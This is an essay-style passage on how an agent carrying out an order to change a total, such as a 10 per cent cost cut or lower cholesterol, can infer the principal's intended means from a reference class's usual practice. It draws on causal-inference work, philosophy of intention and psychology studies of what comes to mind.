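# Inferring a Principal's Intended Means from What Others in the Same Position Have Done

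## What does an order to change a total leave open?

People in charge often give instructions about a total, an average or an index. A board wants costs cut by a tenth, a doctor wants a patient's cholesterol lower, or a minister wants shorter average waiting times. Many different changes could achieve each of these results, so whoever carries out the instruction has to work out which ones the giver had in mind. One way is to look at what other people in the same position did when they pursued the same goal, and treat that as a first estimate of what this person intends. Courts reason this way when they interpret a broker's or an employee's instructions in light of trade custom, and most people do it at work. How well it works depends on how much the instruction left open and on what "intends" covers.

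Suppose the head of a mid-sized company tells her finance director to cut operating costs by 10 per cent, without saying how. He could freeze hiring and let the payroll shrink as people leave, renegotiate supplier contracts, or lay people off. He could also defer maintenance on the buildings and machines, which lowers this year's spending but probably raises some later year's. Or he could do something nobody in the trade has tried, such as sharing delivery vans with the company's main competitor. If each of the five options saved the full 10 per cent, total operating costs would be the same whichever he picked, but the effects on the staff, the suppliers and the state of the machines two years later would differ a great deal.

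The head in this example is the principal, the person or body that gives the instruction. The finance director is the agent, the person, organisation or AI system that carries it out. Lower operating costs are an aggregate goal, meaning a goal about a total, average or index that many different underlying changes could satisfy. Each of the five courses is a realization, one particular set of underlying changes that brings the total to the value she asked for. If the finance director looked up what the heads of similar companies did when they wanted costs down, and how often they did each thing, he would have a repertoire, and its most frequent entry would be the usual means. Those other heads are his reference class, the people whose record he takes as evidence about her. His prior is the set of probabilities he would give the five realizations based on that record, before considering anything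 he knows about this head.

Companies often give such orders, and some leave more open than others. Disney asked some managers to aim for annual savings of 20 per cent, which could include job cuts and other reductions, according to RTTNews' *Disney Reportedly Mulls Thousands Of Job Cuts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The Information's *Microsoft Cloud President Asks Leaders to Find 20% Cost Cuts* describes how the president of Microsoft's Azure cloud business told the senior leaders of a group of about 11,500 people to come up with cuts of the same size, so finding the means was part of their task.

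In January 2026 Volkswagen's chief executive and finance chief presented top managers with a plan to cut costs by 20 per cent across all brands by the end of 2028. Republic World's *Volkswagen Plans To Cut Costs by 20% by End 2028* (2026), citing the German business monthly Manager Magazin, reports that it remained unclear at the meeting where the savings would come from, and that plant closures might be under consideration. The head of the works council replied that a deal from the end of 2024 had expressly ruled out plant closures and layoffs for operational reasons. A manager who knew only the 20 per cent figure would have counted closures among the options, while one who also knew about the 2024 deal would have ruled them out, or at least expected a fight. An order to change a total therefore leaves open only some of the ways to reach the number, because the principal's other commitments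 rule out the rest.

### Ambiguous manipulations

A company with forty cost lines that must save a given sum faces one equation in forty unknowns. The finance director can choose thirty-nine of the changes more or less freely, and the total then determines the last one. The equation provides no basis for choosing between solutions.

Philosophers of causation have met the same problem. Their theories usually assume that how somebody sets a variable to a given value makes no difference to the rest of the system. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, argue that this often fails for variables that are functions of other variables. Their hypothetical example is total cholesterol, which is determined by the levels of LDL and HDL together. LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Researchers who don't know about the two kinds notice that heart disease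 goes with high cholesterol, and they recommend low-cholesterol diets. But the diets lower LDL and HDL in different proportions, so experiments with them give different results. Two diets can reach the same medium total, yet one makes heart disease more likely and the other makes it less likely. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when the value set for a variable does not determine the values of the underlying variables that produce the effects.

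Whether the ambiguity matters depends on which outcome one cares about. Spirtes and Scheines also describe a variant in which the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. In that variant, changing the total has a determinate effect on heart disease, but its effect on a second disease that depends only on HDL remains open. Similarly, if the head of the company cared only about this year's operating costs, the finance director could choose any of the five realizations. His choice matters because the head presumably also cares about the workforce, the machines and next year.

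Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways to answer someone who asks how setting total cholesterol to medium will affect heart disease. One can give the whole range of possible effects, take a Bayesian approach and put prior probabilities on the underlying variables, say "can't tell", or name a single effect as if it were the only one. They consider the last answer misleading, and they say a randomized trial would produce it, because the trial's results would not show how much the effect depended on the way the experimenters changed the total.

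The finance director has the same choices. He can take the list back to the head, assign probabilities to what she might want, or admit that he does not know. He can also lay off a tenth of the staff and report that he did what she ordered. This is the misleading answer, and an agent can easily give it when one means is so common in the trade that "cut costs" and "lay people off" sound like the same instruction. Using a repertoire as a prior is the Bayesian reply, which is honest only while the less common means keep some probability.

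The budget and cholesterol cases differ in two ways. People who manipulate total cholesterol may not know that it has parts, whereas the head knows that wages and maintenance are separate budget lines and still didn't mention them. And the dieter's doctor lacks a fact about the body, while the finance director lacks a fact about what someone wants, which may not exist.

An order to raise an average, like an order to raise a sum, leaves open how to do it. With two quantities, someone can raise both a little, raise one a lot, or raise one by more than the other falls. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) describes a small model with two pairs of quantities, in which the first X drives the first Y and the second Y drives the second X. A person who works on the first pair finds that the average of X influences the average of Y, and a person who works on the second pair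 finds the reverse. Both have observed correctly, but they disagree about which average is the cause because they worked on different pairs.

Their everyday examples are closer to the company's case. If a household is persuaded not to start the dishwasher at a certain hour, its electricity use in that hour falls. Its use later in the evening rises if somebody runs the machine then, but not if somebody washes up by hand. A strict speed limit takes traffic off a road by sending drivers down other roads, while new public transport does so without diverting drivers. A mayor's officials could carry out an order for "less traffic on this street" either way, but the speed limit would put more traffic on neighbouring streets.

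### Four things "the intended means" could name

So the finance director has good reason to ask what means the head intended. "Intended" could refer to the means she pictured when she gave the order, those she would have chosen if he had asked her, or those she would approve on learning that he had used them. People sometimes also use it for means she merely authorised, which include anything her order gave him the power to do, whether or not she would like it.

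In easy cases all of these coincide. But suppose the head was thinking of layoffs when she spoke, because her previous company did it that way, and did not know that the three largest supply contracts run out in March. If the finance director had brought her that fact and a list of options, she would have chosen to renegotiate the contracts, but he acts without consulting her. If he freezes hiring, she will approve when she hears of it. She would not have chosen it, but it saves the money and nobody loses a job. If he postpones the machine overhaul, he stays within his powers because he controls the maintenance budget, but she will be furious when she finds out. If he signs the van-sharing pact with the competitor, she will be delighted, although only she had the power to sign it.

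She pictured the layoffs, would have chosen the new supplier terms, would only approve of the hiring freeze, and only authorised the deferred maintenance. She would approve of the van pact but did not authorise it. An agent who treats these as the same can defend nearly anything by switching between them. He can truthfully say that she authorised the maintenance, liked the van pact and had the layoffs in mind.

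"What she would have chosen if asked" also needs to specify when she is asked and what she knows. If asked on the spot, with no facts in front of her, the head would say "layoffs", which only repeats the picture she already had, but if she could see the contract dates she would say "suppliers". It is more useful to imagine asking her at the time when the agent has to act, with the facts the agent has then. Even that question sometimes has no answer. Bratman (1984) observes in *Two Faces of Intention* that people occasionally settle on one of several conflicting options that they find equally attractive. If the head is indifferent between a freeze and new supplier terms, asking her will produce a new decision rather than reveal an existing one.

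The head's own idea of what she intended is also less solid than it seems. Janzing and Garrido Mejia imagine a person who starts to exercise more and work less, where the two are linked because a day has only twenty-four hours. The person may have acted on exercise, with less work as the consequence, or the other way round. Janzing and Garrido Mejia are wary of using the person's intention to decide which, because people do not always understand the motives behind their own actions. Similarly, a head who says afterwards that she had meant layoffs all along may be remembering what she intended, or she may be revising the memory.

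For inference, it makes sense to combine the first two senses and keep the others separate. The intended means is then the realization the principal pictured or, if she pictured none, the one she would have chosen if asked. On this definition, layoffs are still the intended means in the story above, even though she would have preferred the suppliers had she known about March. That seems right. The finance director should tell her about the contracts without pretending that she had meant them.

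### Intending an end with no means in mind

The second half of that definition assumes, perhaps wrongly, that someone can sincerely intend a result without having in mind any way to reach it. A head who wants costs down but has no idea how might seem only to wish for lower costs, not intend them, and an agent searching for her intended means would be looking for something that doesn't exist.

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the standard reply. He holds that intentions are states of their own kind, not bundles of desires and beliefs as many philosophers had thought, and that they are typically parts of larger plans by which people coordinate what they do over time and with each other. He can rationally want to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing that he cannot do both, but he cannot rationally intend both. By the same test, which applies whether or not she has chosen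 a means, the head intends her saving rather than merely wishing for it if she will not also commit herself to spending that she believes would make it impossible.

Bratman (1987) developed this into a full theory, in which intentions are elements of partial plans. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988), a paper about designing artificial agents with limited time to think, gives the clearest short account of this partiality. Bratman, Israel and Pollack point out that agents often decide on an end and leave the means for later. Someone may decide to pick up a book at the bookstore before deciding which route to take or which credit card to use. They call this structural partiality and think it sensible, because deliberation takes time, the world changes in the meantime, and a detailed plan for the distant future is often not worth making. The head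 who stops at "10 per cent" may be avoiding a decision she would have to revise in a month anyway.

Bratman and colleagues require a planner to fill in a partial plan over time, with subplans at least as extensive as she believes she needs to carry it out. So the head is not irrational in January for having no means in mind, but she would be if the year were nearly over and no one had worked out where the money would come from. The 2017 article *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* treats this filling-in as a rational norm in its own right, one that links a person's earlier and later reasoning.

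The plans a person already has also restrict how she may fill in a new one, so a principal may have ruled out several means without having any in mind. In the bookstore case, a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch is inconsistent with a plan to pay for the book in cash, but consistent with a plan merely to buy it, since one could pay by card. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman later summarizes partial plans as posing problems of means and filtering the solutions. Suppose the head who asked the finance director for the cut has also decided to open a second site in the spring and staff it with new people. That rules out a hiring freeze, however many other companies have used one, even though she never thought about hiring when she asked for the cut.

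Bratman was describing a person who fills in her own plan. An order divides that work between the head, who knows her other plans, and the finance director, who fills in the details of this one. Much of the difficulty in acting on someone else's aggregate goal comes from this division. If the head hasn't mentioned the second site, for example, the finance director may learn of it only after the freeze has begun.

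Another of Bratman's arguments gives a reason not to infer intention from blame. A player tries to hit two targets in a pair of linked video games, knowing that the machines make it impossible to hit both, and hits one. Bratman says that the player hit it intentionally. But the player could not have intended to hit that target without being irrational, because by symmetry he would also have intended to hit the other, and he knew he could not hit both. A person can therefore do something intentionally without having intended exactly that. Bratman adds that our interest in holding people responsible may shape what we count as intentional without changing our account of what was in their minds. He is writing about a person's own acts, but the same caution applies to orders. Staff may rightly hold the head answerable for layoffs that her order set off, but that is no evidence that she intended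 them.

### Examples in the speaker's mind

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1972 that even when the principal did have examples in mind, those examples need not determine what she asked for. He was writing in The New York Review of Books about Richard Nixon's demand for judges who read the Constitution strictly. He criticised a theory of meaning that he thought lawyers relied on without noticing. According to that theory, when the framers wrote vague words such as "due process of law", they meant only the violations they had in mind, or at most those they would have recognised if they had thought of them.

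Dworkin imagines telling his children not to treat others unfairly. He has examples in mind, or could quickly find some, but he would deny that his meaning was limited to them. He expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he had not thought of and could not have thought of. If one of them later convinces him that something he had considered fair was unfair, he will say that his instruction covered the case from the start, not that he has changed it. He meant the family to follow the concept of fairness. His own theory of what fairness requires is one conception of it, and he gave that conception no special standing. If he had instead listed his wishes on the controversial cases, or told the children to apply Bentham's utilitarianism, his own view would have been central to the instruction.

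The children are still not free to do as they please. Dworkin's essay says explicitly that an appeal to a concept sets a standard which those who receive it must try to meet and may fail to meet. A means can therefore be authorised without being intended. A finance director is wrong to conclude that the principal doesn't mind how the total is changed just because she didn't say how.

The argument carries over only partly to a cost target, because "10 per cent", unlike fairness, is not something people can understand better or worse. They can, however, better understand the part the head left unsaid, presumably something like "without damaging the company". She and the finance director may disagree about what damages a company. If he shows her that putting off the overhaul will wreck the machines, she can accept that her order excluded it all along, even if deferred maintenance was the example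 she had in mind. If instead she had said "cut costs by 10 per cent, and do it by not replacing people who leave", she would have specified the means herself. The finance director could then propose a cleverer idea for her to accept or refuse, but he could not present it as an interpretation of what she said.

Capital punishment was standard and unquestioned when the framers forbade cruel and unusual punishments. Dworkin argues that this would settle whether the ban covers capital punishment only if they had meant to lay down their own conception of cruelty rather than appeal to the concept. Many lawyers dispute this as constitutional law, but it is hard to resist as a point about instructions. The common practice of a time and place is good evidence of what a speaker would have had in mind. How much weight that deserves depends on whether she was setting out her own list or setting a standard.

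### What a repertoire is evidence of

A repertoire records the means people chose when they had the goal. Of the four senses, it therefore bears most directly on what the principal would have chosen if asked, since the others in the reference class have, in effect, already been asked. The finance director can also use it to infer what the head pictured, because familiar means come to mind first, but that takes a further step from what people do to what they imagine. Rarity is poor evidence of disapproval, because most heads may happily accept a means that few of them choose. Frequency alone does not confer authority either, however common deferred maintenance may be. Where the heads of other companies also said only "10 per cent" and their finance directors chose the means, the record shows what agents picked and principals put up with, so it is evidence of approval more than of choice.

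## Why would other people's choices show what this principal meant?

The finance director has a record of what other heads decided, and he needs a reason to think it shows what this one meant. The same few means may come to mind for everyone in her position, or experienced people may tend to act on the first means that fits. People in the same job also share training and copy each other. And a speaker can deliberately leave a gap that she expects custom to fill. These explanations are compatible, but they fail under different conditions, so it matters which ones apply to her.

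### What comes to mind

People who want to lower costs don't consider every possible way to do it, and the head will think of a few. Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*, tested whether the options people think of are the common ones or the ones that are both common and good.

Their first experiment used 40 everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. A hundred people recruited online each gave either the average or the ideal amount for 20 of them. Another hundred typed the first number that came to mind, if possible within five seconds. For television, people put the average at 3.38 hours and the ideal at 1.63, and the numbers that came to mind averaged 2.87. The first-to-mind figure fell between the average and the ideal for 26 of the 40 quantities, compared with about a third expected by chance. Averages predicted these figures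 much more strongly than ideals did (regression weights of 0.77 and 0.18), but a model with both fitted clearly better than one with averages alone. In one of the odd exceptions, the drinks a "frat bro" has in a weekend, the numbers that came to mind averaged 15.64, well above both the average (11.12) and the ideal (6.63).

The second experiment used an invented hobby, "flubbing". Half of the 400 participants read that doctors advised doing as much of it as possible, and half read that more than a few minutes a week was dangerous. Everyone then saw how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed in the past week, with a health grade for each amount. For some participants the amounts clustered around 45 minutes, and for others around 35 and 75. Then, without warning, Bear and colleagues asked for the first number of minutes that came to mind. The average was 60.47 among participants told that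 flubbing was healthy and 33.78 among those told it was unhealthy, although the two groups had seen the same amounts.

Bear and colleagues compared two ways in which frequency and goodness might combine:

- additive: w₁ × frequency(x) + w₂ × goodness(x) + C
- multiplicative: frequency(x) × goodness(x) + C

Here x is a number of minutes, w₁ and w₂ are weights, and C is a small constant that gives every amount some probability. The multiplicative model fit much better than the others. Its negative log likelihood, a measure of misfit, was 1,567, compared with 1,642 for the additive model, which had two more adjustable parameters, and 1,674 for the model that used frequency alone. Bear and colleagues put the evidence for the multiplicative model over the additive one at more than 10³² to 1.

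In the fitted model for healthy flubbing, the goodness of an amount x below 80 minutes is e^(0.084(x − 80)) + 0.047, which gives about 0.10 for 45 minutes and 0.23 for 60. When the amounts cluster around 45 minutes, 60 minutes is about 0.6 times as common as 45 but more than twice as good. Leaving C aside, the product of these ratios implies that 60 minutes should come to mind about 1.4 times as often as 45.

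A follow-up with 101 people tested whether goodness in particular mattered, rather than any extra information. Labels showing how healthy each amount was lowered the first number that came to mind more than labels showing the altitude at which people flubbed (34.59 against 41.16 minutes), though the difference was barely statistically significant.

If means of cutting costs come to mind the way minutes of flubbing do, the head will mostly think of means that are common in her trade and that she considers decent. A finance director who knows the trade can then guess her short list, except where her idea of a good means differs from other people's. If he asks colleagues for the normal way to cut costs, their answers may partly reflect what they approve of. In Bear and Knobe's *Normality*, people put the average amount of television at about four hours a day and the "normal" amount at about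 three.

### From amounts to means

That "if" is a large assumption, because participants in these experiments named amounts and had no goal to reach. *People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve* (Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger, 2024) cites a fuller 2020 paper by Bear and colleagues as part of the evidence for a "good-action bias", meaning that people who can consider only a few options tend to consider those that have generally had high value. Extending these findings from television and flubbing to layoffs and supplier contracts is still an inference.

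Morris, Phillips and colleagues came closer to the head's situation in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, by giving people something to decide. They asked participants to imagine they had just had dental surgery, had to avoid seeds, moist food and too much chewing, and were deciding what to cook that night. Participants then listed every dish that had crossed their minds, and rated how well each suited the restrictions and how much they liked it in general. General liking predicted what came to mind about three times as strongly as suitability did (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.16), but participants chose among those dishes according to suitability.

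If the head works the same way, she draws her short list of options from past experience, then chooses among them by looking at the case in front of her. In an ordinary year, experience and the case at hand favor much the same choice. In an unusual year, the record of past choices is a better guide to which options she thought of than to which one she would choose.

Morris and colleagues also report a result that weakens the case for counting frequencies. How often people said they ate a dish predicted whether it came to mind much less strongly than how much they liked it did (0.12 against 0.34). In a more artificial task, where people had learned to associate months of the year with points, how often someone had chosen a month had no discernible effect. These frequencies come from a person's own past, whereas Bear and colleagues varied what other people do. A head who has never laid anyone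 off may still think of layoffs because all her competitors do it. Even so, the finance director would probably learn more from what worked at the head's last company than from another fifty entries in the trade record.

Cost cutting is further complicated because most of the options hurt. In another version of the months task, with 1,787 people in the analysis, some participants learned which months earned points and others learned which months lost them. Everyone then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, so the points no longer mattered. Among the people who had earned points, months that had earned more still came to mind more often. Morris and colleagues found no significant effect of value among the people who had only lost points, although the difference between the two groups was marginal. How good an option is may have less effect on whether it comes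 to mind when someone is choosing between losses.

*What comes to mind?*, by Mills and Phillips, proposes a rival account in which people sample from whichever part of their mental map of a category is most relevant to the question. Nautilus, a science magazine, describes seven later experiments by the same pair with over 2,000 people, on categories such as zoo animals and kitchen appliances. It reports that whether an item came to mind depended on its place on that map, not on its value or familiarity. This would explain the frat bro's fifteen drinks. It would also mean that the wording of an order matters, since "cut costs" and "get more efficient" may call up different means of reaching the same total. The record of other people's choices would still be useful, but mainly the choices of those who had put the goal to themselves in similar terms.

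People can also reason in the other direction, from the options that occur to someone to what she likes. Suppose the head thinks aloud, "layoffs, the suppliers, maybe share vans with the competition". Layoffs and suppliers would have occurred to anybody, so the finance director learns little about her from them. Sharing vans is a rare idea, so it probably occurred to her because she likes it. *Inverse option generation* reports four studies in which ordinary people draw this kind of conclusion from the uncommon options that occur to others.

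### Acting on the first option that fits

Someone with a short list of options still has to choose one. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about decisions they had made under pressure, and found that the commanders had seldom compared options. A commander recognised the type of fire, thought of the usual response and imagined carrying it out. He ordered it if he saw no problem, and otherwise adjusted it or went on to the next most typical response. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

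Someone who decides this way usually has a means in mind when she gives an order, likely the one that others with her experience would use. A senior emergency doctor who tells a junior to bring a patient's blood pressure down is probably thinking of a particular drug, and her colleagues would probably think of the same one.

The head of a company, by contrast, has weeks to plan a budget and must defend it to a board, so she can compare options, and her ideas may become more personal the longer she looks. People typically come up with their best options first and their most idiosyncratic last, according to a 2022 study cited in *Different Trajectories through Option Space in Humans and LLMs*. The record of others' choices should therefore be a better guide to an order she gave in passing than to one she had considered for a month.

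Recognition also fails when the principal is new to the job and has few past cases to compare with the current one. It fails, too, when she and the agent recognise different things. Suppose the head of a company sees an ordinary slump, but her finance director sees a major customer leaving for good. The finance director will look up what companies do when they lose a major customer, and he may find an accurate answer to a problem she does not think she has.

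### Shared training and imitation

Heads of similar companies might also make similar choices because of outside pressures. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations in an established field become more alike even when this does not make them more efficient. Governments push them towards the same practices, as do the larger organisations they depend on. Managers who are unsure what works copy organisations that look successful. Professionals learn the same methods in similar degree courses and professional networks, and carry them from one employer to the next.

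DiMaggio and Powell expected managers to imitate others more when they do not know which means lead to which ends, and when their goals are ambiguous. Many orders to cut costs by a tenth fit that description. If this head is as unsure as the others were, she will probably look for savings in the same places.

When people copy each other, an agent can use the record of their choices to infer what his principal intends, even if that record would be nearly useless to someone looking for the best policy. Suppose that one company laid people off and forty-nine copied it. The fifty cases are little stronger evidence than one that layoffs are a good way to save money, but they are much stronger evidence of what the next company's head will do, provided that she copies too.

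People often fail to separate what is common from what ought to be. *How "is" shapes "ought" for folk-biological concepts* (Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo, 2022) reports four studies with 591 people, who often explained a frequent feature of an animal by its function and, as a result, judged that the animal ought to have it. They were less inclined to do so when the feature had become common for some reason other than its usefulness. The studies were about animals, but a head who sees layoffs everywhere could easily assume that they are common because they work. Her approval would then come partly from how common layoffs are, and the finance director would be right that she approves of them even if the whole trade was wrong to think they work.

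He will be wrong about her if she isn't under the pressures that shaped the other heads' choices. Half of the companies in the record may have laid people off because their banks insisted, while hers has no debt. Or the other heads may have come up through finance, while she came up through engineering. The entries would look the same, but they would show what those heads had to do or had learned to do, and neither influence applies to her.

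### What a speaker can leave unsaid

The head could also expect her listener to draw conclusions from what she left out of her order.

The philosopher Paul Grice described the general pattern in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). He treated conversation as a cooperative activity in which people say as much as its purpose requires and no more. In one of his examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The driver may assume that, as far as the passer-by knows, the garage is open, because otherwise the remark wouldn't help him.

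The head told the finance director to "cut costs by 10 per cent" without saying how. If she had wanted the van-sharing pact, she would have needed to say so, because the finance director could never have guessed it. If she wanted layoffs, and both of them knew that companies in this trade cut costs that way, she didn't need to add "by layoffs". Her not naming a method is therefore evidence that she meant the usual one.

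This works only if the custom is common ground between them. David Lewis gave the classic account of such shared expectations in *Convention* (1969). When a telephone call is cut off, it hardly matters who rings back as long as one person rings and the other waits. Once the people of a town have settled on the original caller ringing back, each does his part because he expects the others to do theirs. Everyone also knows that everyone expects this, so the two callers don't have to say who will ring.

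The way people in the trade understand the order can be a convention in this sense. If "cut costs", with nothing added, has come to mean "reduce headcount", a head can rely on that meaning as the caller relies on the other person to wait. Layoffs themselves are not a convention, because she can have reasons to prefer them whatever her competitors do.

The head's silence is evidence for a particular means only if one practice is dominant and she expected the finance director to act at once. Suppose 40 per cent of companies freeze hiring, 35 per cent renegotiate with suppliers and 25 per cent lay people off. Each of these means has a fair chance of having come to her mind, so the figures still bear on what she was thinking. But she could not have expected him to settle on the freeze without being told, so her silence doesn't favour any of the three. If she assumed that he would come back with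 proposals, she had no reason to mention means at all, and he should read nothing into the omission.

### A principal who dislikes the usual means

These explanations usually lead to the same conclusion, so it is hard to tell which one the finance director is relying on. They lead to different conclusions about a head who knows that most companies lay people off but dislikes layoffs.

Invented numbers can show how much her dislike of layoffs would affect what she pictures. Suppose half of the companies in the record used layoffs, 30 per cent a hiring freeze and 20 per cent new supplier terms, and that she would rate these 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 for goodness. If frequency and goodness multiply, as they did for flubbing, layoffs get about 11 per cent of her first thoughts, the freeze 51 and the suppliers 38. If the two add, with equal weights, layoffs get 21 per cent. Either way, layoffs are the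 least likely of the three to come to her mind first, even though they are the most common in the record.

Her silence suggests the opposite. She knew that layoffs are the usual practice in the trade and that the finance director would probably make them unless she objected. A cooperative speaker who hated the idea would have added "but no layoffs". She didn't, so he may conclude that she would accept them.

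But if her dislike of layoffs keeps her from thinking of them, she can't rule them out either, so her silence isn't evidence that she consents to them.

It is uncertain whether dislike does this. In *The Development of the "First Thing That Comes to Mind"* (2025), adults' first-to-mind answers shifted when they learned only what made an invented tool better, but not when they learned only what made it worse. Morris and colleagues found that the very worst months came to mind somewhat more often than the general trend predicted. Ongchoco and colleagues found that people solving block puzzles can turn to low-value options first when the problem rewards it. A head who dreads layoffs may think of them at once in order to forbid them. The riskier case could be a milder dislike, too weak to make her issue a warning but strong enough to make her regret the result. Both suggestions are speculative,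 because they extrapolate from studies of puzzles and the names of months.

The recognition account supports a more modest answer. An experienced head would think of layoffs first, imagine how they would go, dislike the result and move on to the next most typical means. The finance director should then expect her to choose that second option.

Shared training and imitation also create a risk of counting the same dislike twice. Most heads presumably dislike layoffs, and many order them anyway. Their recorded choices already reflect that dislike, so the finance director should mark layoffs down further only if this head dislikes them more than the others did.

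What he knows about her also matters. If she has often told him how much she hated the layoffs at her last company, that is common ground too. She can rely on it just as she relies on the custom of the trade, so she doesn't need to say "no layoffs". He can take her silence as evidence in favour of layoffs only if she has kept her dislike to herself, and in that case he can't know that the conclusion is wrong.

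## Can the case for a goal depend on the usual means?

The finance director may never learn how the head expected costs to be cut when she gave the order, but he may well know why she wants them down. Suppose she has read that companies in her trade that cut costs by a tenth were stronger three years later. Most of them froze hiring and renegotiated with suppliers, so their results are evidence that those measures help a company. Few of them deferred maintenance, so the results provide little evidence about doing that. If the finance director defers maintenance, he will reach her target, but her reason for wanting it will no longer apply.

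This argument for following the repertoire requires the finance director to know only that the head wants the total changed because earlier changes did good. He doesn't need to know what came to her mind or what she left unsaid. Even if she pictured no means, if he asked her to choose one, she would presumably choose one that her reason applies to.

### Ten units of cholesterol

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on the means. Suppose that total cholesterol is LDL plus HDL, that each unit of LDL adds 2 to a patient's risk score, and that each unit of HDL subtracts 1. A doctor wants the patient's total cholesterol to fall by 10.

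| How the total falls by 10 | Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from LDL | −10 | 0 | −20 |
| All from HDL | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Mostly from LDL | −8 | −2 | −14 |
| LDL falls further while HDL rises | −12 | +2 | −26 |

If earlier patients lost 8 units of LDL and 2 of HDL, the doctor has learned that a fall of 10 units lowers the risk score by 14. This holds for the treatment those patients had, but not for the other three. If a share s of a 10-unit fall comes from LDL and the rest from HDL, risk changes by 10 − 30s, so it rises when LDL makes up less than a third of the fall. A junior colleague who found a new drug that mainly lowered HDL could follow the doctor's order exactly and leave the patient worse off.

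The means would not matter if each unit of either kind of cholesterol added 2 to the score. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) calls this case proportional aggregation, meaning that each component affects the outcome in proportion to its weight in the total. The paper considers this a strong assumption. For schooling, it would mean that extra time in kindergarten raises later wages as much as extra time in high school.

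The junior colleague wouldn't need the record either if he knew the separate effects of LDL and HDL. He would work on LDL alone and lower the score by 20 instead of the usual 14. The argument therefore applies to agents who know that earlier changes worked but not which parts of those changes were responsible.

### How a change is spread over the parts

Tsao and colleagues give a general form to what the table does by hand. They define an "aggregate-constrained component intervention distribution", or ACID. For any value a that somebody gives the total, this component intervention distribution states how likely each combination of component values is. They write it P*(a₁, …, a_k; a), where a₁ to a_k are the values of the k components. It is valid, in their sense, if it meets three conditions:

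- Surgicality: whoever sets the total also sets the components, and cuts them off from whatever normally causes them.
- Aggregation rule: the components still add up, with their usual weights, to the value asked for.
- Value independence: one more unit of the total has the same expected effect wherever the total starts.

In the cholesterol case, the treatment has to override the diet and genes that would otherwise set the patient's LDL and HDL. The falls in LDL and HDL have to add up to 10. A fall from 240 to 230 also has to do as much good as a fall from 200 to 190.

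Suppose that each component's average value rises in a straight line with the total. The effect of one more unit of the total is then a weighted sum:

effect = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + β_k d_k

Here β_j is the effect of one unit of component j on the outcome, and d_j is how much that component rises, on average, when the total rises by one. If α_j is the weight of component j in the total, then α₁d₁ + … + α_k d_k must equal 1. For cholesterol, both weights are 1, the effects are 2 and −1, and the usual treatment has d-values of 0.8 and 0.2. The combined effect is therefore 2(0.8) − 1(0.2) = 1.4 per unit of total cholesterol, or 14 for a change of 10.

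The β-values are properties of the patient's body, while the d-values depend on the means. Tsao and colleagues therefore argue that any causal claim about an aggregate presupposes such a distribution, though people usually leave it unstated. If they are right, the claim "cutting costs makes companies stronger" is incomplete without a description of how the companies spread the cuts. A head who relies on the claim is also assuming something about how the cuts are spread, even if she hasn't thought about it.

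Some writers on causation would disagree. *Authors’ Reply to: VanderWeele et al., Chiolero, and Schooling et al*, part of a dispute among epidemiologists, points out that Judea Pearl and James Woodward count any logically possible adjustment of a variable as an intervention. They would see no intrinsic difficulty with the effect of obesity, for example, although people can lose weight in many ways. But the reply adds that they would require a model that properly represents how the variables are related. When a total is just the sum of parts with different effects, such a model has to include the parts and some rule for how they change. The objection is therefore stronger for a state like obesity than for a total like a budget.

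Janzing and Garrido Mejia raise the same difficulty about gross national product. To discuss its effect on employment, one has to decide which of the many policies that influence it count as interventions on it. They propose starting from a set of elementary actions and defining causal relations by what those actions change. If the set consisted of the policies that governments commonly use, "growth creates jobs" would be a claim about what happens when governments use them. Those policies would then be part of what the claim means, as well as evidence for it.

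The third condition, value independence, easily fails for costs. Tsao and colleagues construct an example in which each unit has an effect of 2 while the total is in the middle of its range, where only one of two components moves, and an effect of 2.5 near the end of the range, where both move. Similarly, companies that cut costs by 3 per cent may only have left vacancies unfilled, while those that cut 10 per cent also had to lay people off. If the head's evidence comes from small cuts, it doesn't cover the cut she has ordered.

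### The means behind the evidence

The means that produced the evidence may also differ from the ones most people use. Economists who cannot run an experiment often look for an "instrument", something that shifts the quantity they are studying and affects the outcome only through it. For example, Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used people's quarter of birth to estimate how education affects wages.

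Tsao and colleagues show that such an estimate weights each component by how far the instrument moved it. In one of their simulations, a unit of the first component has an effect of 1 and a unit of the second has an effect of 2. The instrument moves both equally, so the estimate is 1.5 per unit of the total. But a policy that raises only the second component has an effect of 2 per unit of the total, and one that raises the first by two units and lowers the second by one has no effect. The estimate is right only for a policy that moves both equally. Tsao and colleagues call such a policy highly contrived, because matching the instrument would require either detailed knowledge of how it moves the components or an extraordinary coincidence.

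The finance director may be in an easier position. If the head's confidence comes from watching other companies freeze hiring, the director can freeze hiring. But if it comes from a single study of companies that renegotiated their supply contracts, the argument favours renegotiation, even if layoffs are far more common in the industry. The argument supports the usual means only when the evidence comes from general practice.

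### Versions of a treatment

Epidemiologists face the same problem when a treatment comes in several versions. In *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, a working paper published in a journal in 2013, VanderWeele and Hernan (2011) write Y(a, k) for the outcome if someone sets the treatment to a by means k. For example, the treatment might be surgery and the means one of three surgeons. A patient who cannot choose her surgeon needs to know the average outcome of surgery across the three. So does a health service comparing surgery with radiation, because its best surgeon cannot do every operation.

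VanderWeele and Hernan also define effects for a treatment whose version, G, is drawn at random from a fixed distribution, using the expected outcome E[Y(a, G)]. Tsao and colleagues equate that distribution with their own component intervention distribution.

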